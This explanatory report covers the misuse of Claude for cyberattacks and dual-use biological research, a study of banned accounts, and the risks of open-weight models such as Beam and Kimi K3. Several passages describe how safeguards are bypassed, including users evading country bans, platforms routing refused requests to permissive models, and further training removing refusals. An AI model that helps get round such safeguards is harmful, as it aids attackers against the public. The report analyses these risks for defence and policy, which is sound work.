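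The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". That is mostly right, since Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, although some attackers used AI to find previously unknown flaws. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. They also directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the harm.

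### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify what the person did, so the sample doesn't represent all attackers, or even all the accounts that Anthropic banned.

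Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. In 69% of the accounts, they used it to develop attack tools, usually malware. In only 54 accounts (6.5%), they used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Because this score is a sum, someone who builds working malware gets a substantial score even if investigators know of no victim. Adding the ratings is a sensible way to decide which accounts need attention, but the score doesn't estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

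The average score was 46.8, and the 54 accounts that moved through victims' networks averaged 56.4. The espionage campaign of September 2025 scored 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues infer that the danger comes less from the number of techniques than from software that lets AI link them into a complete attack. The higher scores for work inside a network are less informative, because the scoring gives such work more weight.

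The most worrying result is that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. There were about 0.50 of these higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half (33.5 ÷ 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 ÷ 43.9), an increase by a factor of about 2.5. With no change in attackers' behavior, the share would still have risen this much if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts while its success with low-risk ones stayed the same.

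Detection could have improved that much within a year, since Anthropic was developing new methods throughout. But Guru and colleagues also found that attackers' requests had shifted somewhat from building tools towards exploring networks and removing data, which is consistent with a real change in behaviour. The rise probably has both causes, but the published figures can't separate them.

They also don't show how many attackers Anthropic missed. Outside tips could help to estimate this. If partners independently identified 50 malicious accounts and Anthropic had already banned 40 of them, Anthropic would appear to be catching about 80% of such accounts. The estimate would be too high if both tended to notice the same careless attackers, which seems likely, but even a rough upper limit would be useful.

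### Five biological cases

The September report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

| Research, in general terms | How people used Claude | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
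| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Tried to write a grant application; later got editorial help with research papers | Blocked the application |
| Adapting a dangerous animal virus to mammals | Planned studies and analysed data over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted a full grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour | Did not block it |
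| Designing molecules from animal venoms | Built a catalogue and a design program for possible drugs | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Did computer design work and wrote progress reports | Let most of it through |

The first two cases involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. This work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early or develop a vaccine, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The third project was a proposal to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. The venom project's stated aims were medical and included new painkillers, but its catalogue also covered molecules that could paralyse.

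None of the users said they wanted to cause harm. Anthropic points out that a sophisticated weapons programme would be unlikely to reveal such an intention, and that its scientists might not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Anthropic therefore relied partly on context. The military institute made the first case more worrying, and in the fifth, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague. But armies also do defensive research, and scientists may be secretive because they fear competitors. In Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon.

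Anthropic could ban the accounts without settling that question, because the users had got round its ban on access from certain countries. This was the only reason it gave for the bans over the venom and toxin projects. According to Volz, Anthropic also preferred to be cautious because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. Some of the people it cut off may have been working on vaccines or medicines.

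Claude's help varied widely. In the second case, Anthropic judged it mainly clerical, and the research was at a very early stage. The grant application in the third case shows that a newer model can save an expert much more time, but a trained virologist could have written one without AI. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states it considers adversaries want American models for dual-use work and will evade controls to get them. It does not claim that Claude brought any biological attack closer.

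The first case led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and alerted other AI companies and the authorities, but the operator returned within days. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform used more permissive models from other developers. Someone refused by one company's model may therefore still get the answer from another's, though possibly a weaker one.

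### How biosecurity experts reacted

Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release and told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Anthropic's evidence doesn't support a description that strong, because the company did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Weber also proposed restricting such models to trusted researchers. That proposal doesn't depend on his description, since vetting users is worthwhile even when their intent is unclear.

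Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report in advance. She saw it as real-world evidence that malicious users were covertly seeking AI's help with dangerous pathogens, and warned that such users could hide behind apparently legitimate research. The cases are much stronger evidence that users were secretive than that they meant harm.

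In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel advised readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. He was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the activity. But a report on detected cases could hardly have shown anything else, so it gives little reason for confidence about undetected ones.

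Anthropic gave some indication of how common such work is when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 as potentially concerning, whereas Anthropic said that most were ordinary civilian science and that some had notable dual-use potential.

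Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. This is consistent with the tighter filters it had already placed on Fable.

### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

Google's reports provide a partial check on Anthropic's. Google's Mandiant business helps organisations that attackers have broken into, so it can find misuse of models that Google doesn't run.

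Google and Anthropic describe a similar trend in cyberattacks. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI had made attackers more productive in late 2025, particularly in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, Google reported a shift towards "industrial-scale" use. By November, Google, much like Anthropic before it, was describing attackers who increasingly used groups of AI agents that work on their own.

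Larsen (2026) wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that Google had for the first time caught a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. That belief may be hard to confirm, because finished code may not reveal who or what wrote it. An AI developer with the attacker's conversations would have stronger evidence of how the attacker used AI, while Mandiant has stronger evidence of what happened to the victim. Few published cases include both kinds of evidence.

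Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that Google's September findings support Anthropic's view that the gap between states and smaller groups is narrowing. The agreement is some evidence for that view, but the companies aren't neutral observers, since both sell AI models and Google also sells protection against attacks.

Statistics on software flaws depend less on which users a company catches. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from them that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Such statistics can reveal a change across all attackers, including those who use open-weight models, but defenders' discoveries account for part of the change.

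OpenAI's latest report concerned propaganda campaigns, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), so it offers little to compare with Anthropic's findings. Anthropic is therefore the main public source on detected biological misuse, and no other developer's records are available to show whether its five cases are typical.

### Why no case involved Mythos or Fable

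All the malicious cyber and biological cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case Anthropic reported that involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model was one of distillation, in which someone copied a model's abilities to train another.

This is encouraging, but there was little opportunity for misuse. The report covers nine months, but Fable launched in June and the government ordered its suspension, so the public could use it for only about nine weeks of that period. Anthropic had discovered the first two biological cases and banned the accounts in the last two by the end of May, before Fable was on sale. Mythos was available only to vetted organisations, so the lack of cases there is stronger evidence that the users were well chosen than that the filters work.

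Lack of interest probably doesn't explain the absence of Mythos cases. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. The failed attempts are better evidence for Anthropic's security than the absence of Mythos cases, because the group put that security to the test. However, one group's failure doesn't show that a state would fail too.

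Fable's safeguards may also have moved misuse to Opus models. An attacker who expects Fable's filters to reroute a request to Opus may go straight there. The scientist who drafted the virus grant application used Opus 5, probably at a time when Fable was also available. If Fable's filters would have rerouted the request anyway, the scientist lost nothing by starting with Opus, but the safeguards would still have kept the scientist from using Fable, the stronger model.

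Anthropic kept temporary records of Fable's traffic, which gave it a better chance of noticing any misuse. But the absence of known cases is still weaker evidence about the filters than the second biological case. In that case, investigators could see that a researcher was relying on old models because the classifiers blocked the work on newer ones.

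## Safeguards for models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Anthropic's classifiers can block a request because it passes through Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI can ban an attacker because the attacker needs an account. Someone who runs an open-weight model on hardware they control needs neither the developer's servers nor an account, and leaves no log for investigators. Trusted access also fails, because everybody can get the version that a developer would otherwise reserve for vetted users.

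The only protection that comes with the download is whatever the developer trained into the model, mainly a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Further training can remove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, looked at earlier attempts to make such protections more durable and found that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo them. (A step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters.)

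A developer also can't recall an open model. Anthropic could patch its classifiers and withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing copies of the old one. If a tester finds a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can do little except warn people.

The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has. Three trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people use a hosting company or rent servers. A hosting company can add filters and ban customers, which preserves some control. But an attacker will look for the least careful provider, as with DNA suppliers, and a state can buy its own machines.

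### Four to seven months behind

The danger from open models depends on how capable they are. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

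The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few such simulations.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. Repeated attempts could make up for the model's unreliability if nobody is watching the network, but they won't help with a step the model can never do.

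UK AISI cautions against extending the trend. The closed models in its comparison came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it had measured, and it said its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The evidence therefore can't support a forecast that an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra will arrive between January and April 2027, four to seven months after Astra's release.

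The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the next open model, Kimi K3, in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports in its headline that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, and in the article that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a target and initial access.

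The gap was still large in July, but the best open model had moved six steps further in about a month. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations than to a lack of basic cybersecurity knowledge. This is only mildly reassuring, because small gains in reliability can make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

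### Reflection AI's case for releasing Beam

On 16 October 2026, the American company Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, a day after Meta released a larger one (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026). The full safety evidence is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is dated November, after the weights were already public and the release could not be reversed.

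Reflection AI assessed Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add beyond that of the open models already available. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that, relative to comparable open-weight models, Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats.

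One input was a trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write, but not carry out, a laboratory plan for producing a known dangerous virus, relying only on the model. An expert then checked each plan for 14 parts that a workable plan should contain. These parts made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the stages in order.

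| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

The difference in averages was not statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from one participant, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Only three of the 20 participants scored any points. If the two models were equally helpful, at least two of those three would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time.

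Reflection AI acknowledged most of these weaknesses but still concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. Ten people are also too few to rule out a rare but serious success, because even if nobody in a group of ten writes a dangerous plan, up to about a quarter of all such users might be able to. And one person with no scientific training did score 56 with Kimi K3 in an afternoon.

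Refusals may also explain part of Beam's low score. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the 12 other models, including Kimi K3, refused no more than 35.9%. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training, but Reflection AI's account of the trial does not mention removing it. The low score may therefore partly reflect refusals that a determined attacker would remove.

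The results were different on tests of knowledge. Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, about twice the experts' score. That was the highest score among the 13 models, although four others were within a point of it. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. Beam did worse on more practical computer tasks, coming eleventh in two tests of preparing DNA orders.

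In Irregular's outside test of cyber abilities, Beam had success rates of 43 to 60% on individual skills but completed none of the long attack scenarios. Irregular judged that the model did not materially change the cyber threat.

Together, these results make Reflection AI's decision defensible by the company's own criteria. The best reason is that several downloadable models already had about as much knowledge as Beam, and the trial adds almost nothing to that argument.

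### When each release becomes part of the baseline

Reflection AI's terms are the weaker part of the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success and that each new open model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. The first release raises it to 1.1%, which any developer could call immaterial. After 12 such releases it is above 3%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

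A small trial won't detect steps of this size. If four of ten people had succeeded with a new model and none of ten with the old one, the difference would not be significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.09). A developer that treats "no significant difference" as "no added risk" could approve a model that is far more dangerous than the previous one.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming that someone else might do the same (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its High threshold. OpenAI released gpt-oss after finding that it might add slightly to the biological capability already available from other open models.

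The following year the American company Thinking Machines released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the decision to release them depended mainly on whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. By October, Reflection AI had compared Beam with 12 models, including gpt-oss and Inkling.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | Beam |
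|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with existing open models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compared with a fixed threshold | Yes, OpenAI's High level | No, by its published reasoning | No, by its published reasoning |
| Tested with refusals trained away | Yes | Yes | Not in the published account of the trial |
| Finding | At most a slight addition in biology | No material addition | No material addition |

OpenAI's two comparisons, with a fixed threshold and with other developers' models, were better than one because the threshold doesn't change when a competitor recklessly releases a model. Under a purely relative test, the least cautious developer decides what everyone else may release. Readers learn more about an open model from Thinking Machines' test with refusals removed than from a test of the model as released.

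The accumulation argument has limits, because a model weaker than those already available does not improve the best help an attacker can get, however many such models there are. Beam scored higher than the other models on one test by a third of a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The large improvements come from models such as Kimi K3, and withholding Beam would not have reversed them.

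But a new model can also add to the danger by being cheaper to run or easier to adapt, even if it is no more capable than existing ones. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs only a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class need to run. Cost determines how many victims are worth a cyberattack, so matching another model's ability at a quarter of the cost may matter more than scoring a few points higher on a benchmark. Thinking Machines recognised a related problem and considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation and other features would make existing dangers more accessible.

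Moonshot has set itself a different limit. It said in October that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If that frontier includes closed models, this limit would still allow Moonshot to publish an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra. That would add a great deal of risk, because nobody could restrict the open copy to vetted users.

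### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 took this approach with viruses that infect humans. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested it in language models.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on the same general collection of text but with different filters. The strict filter discarded every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, which removed about 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents for the last phase of training, and restored nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

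The researchers measured the loss with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer to the original questions gave 46% correct, when chance would give 25%. They therefore removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, and created a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities such as common sense, reading and general knowledge.

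The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That was more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. Ordinary further training on unrelated text, which many companies do, quickly undid some of those protections but not the effect of the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training in absolute terms. They expect getting good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 to build the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used. That cost might stop a lone amateur, but it would not stop a state.

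Filtering removes what a model remembers about hazardous topics, but the model can still understand a text about them. When the researchers gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. A different protection, which disrupts how the model processes hazardous topics, helped here, but nothing they tested held up when an attacker could both retrain a model and supply it with information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search can find the missing information, a person could find it without the model, so the uplift may be small. This is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a beginner who has 50 papers and doesn't know which ones matter. Models that search the web for themselves are also now common.

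This limit could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and give only vetted biologists a version connected to a library of the missing material.

Newer work suggests that developers could strengthen data filtering by also suppressing a subject during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To match an unfiltered model's grasp of medical text, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model made with filtering alone. Rathi and Radford, cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), found that filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger models. The largest model they studied had 1.8 billion parameters. Moonshot's newest has about 1,700 times as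 many, and a model that large may be able to infer some of what its developer removed.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Thinking Machines argues that much hazardous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model has to learn from particular documents. Finding a flaw in a program depends more on understanding how programs work. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills, but those skills are a large part of what an attacker needs.

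Reflection AI did roughly the reverse of what this reasoning suggests. It excluded exploits and malware from Beam's training data, but the general filtering it describes covered personal and sexual content, not hazardous biology. Beam's top score on the pathogen questions is consistent with that choice. The company says future filtering will target individual harms.

### The case for openness

Some kinds of safety research require access to a model's parameters. Thinking Machines notes that much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are came from studying open models. Giving vetted researchers access to closed models could replace some of this research, but developers would then choose who examines their work.

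Open models also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers to check its software without sending the code to anyone. Moonshot argues that this helps organisations secure older systems that get little attention. The winning team in an American government contest for automated cyber defence further trained a model to find and fix flaws.

Open weights also protect users from decisions by the developer or its government. Nobody can withdraw an open model as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, or limit it to American organisations. Users can therefore depend on an open model staying available, though the same permanence makes a bad release dangerous.

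Competition is the argument for releasing model weights that companies and governments press hardest. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. If American developers stopped releasing weights, the Chinese models would still be available, and by the companies' own scores they did better than Beam or Meta's model on a common test of agent tasks. This supports releasing models that are no more dangerous than those already available, but not being the first to release a more dangerous one.

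Open models also carry different benefits and risks in cybersecurity and biology. Defenders can use an open model to find software flaws and then repair them, but a country can't protect its population against a new virus in a week. Few users of a general-purpose model need hazardous virology, so developers could filter it out and keep most of the benefits of openness. Biologists who need that material would have to look elsewhere.

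*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing a model's openness on its demonstrated safety and the context of its release. Thinking Machines suggests releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access. Customers could then train the model further through a service while the company keeps the weights, and full release would follow only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would be enough.

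OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have all published assessments covering biology and cyberattacks, though Thinking Machines gives more conclusions than scores. Reflection AI's report also includes biology scores for competitors' open models. For GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the cyber results above come from governments and outside testers. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July. That schedule left enough time for tests on a cyber range, but not for a trial with human participants.
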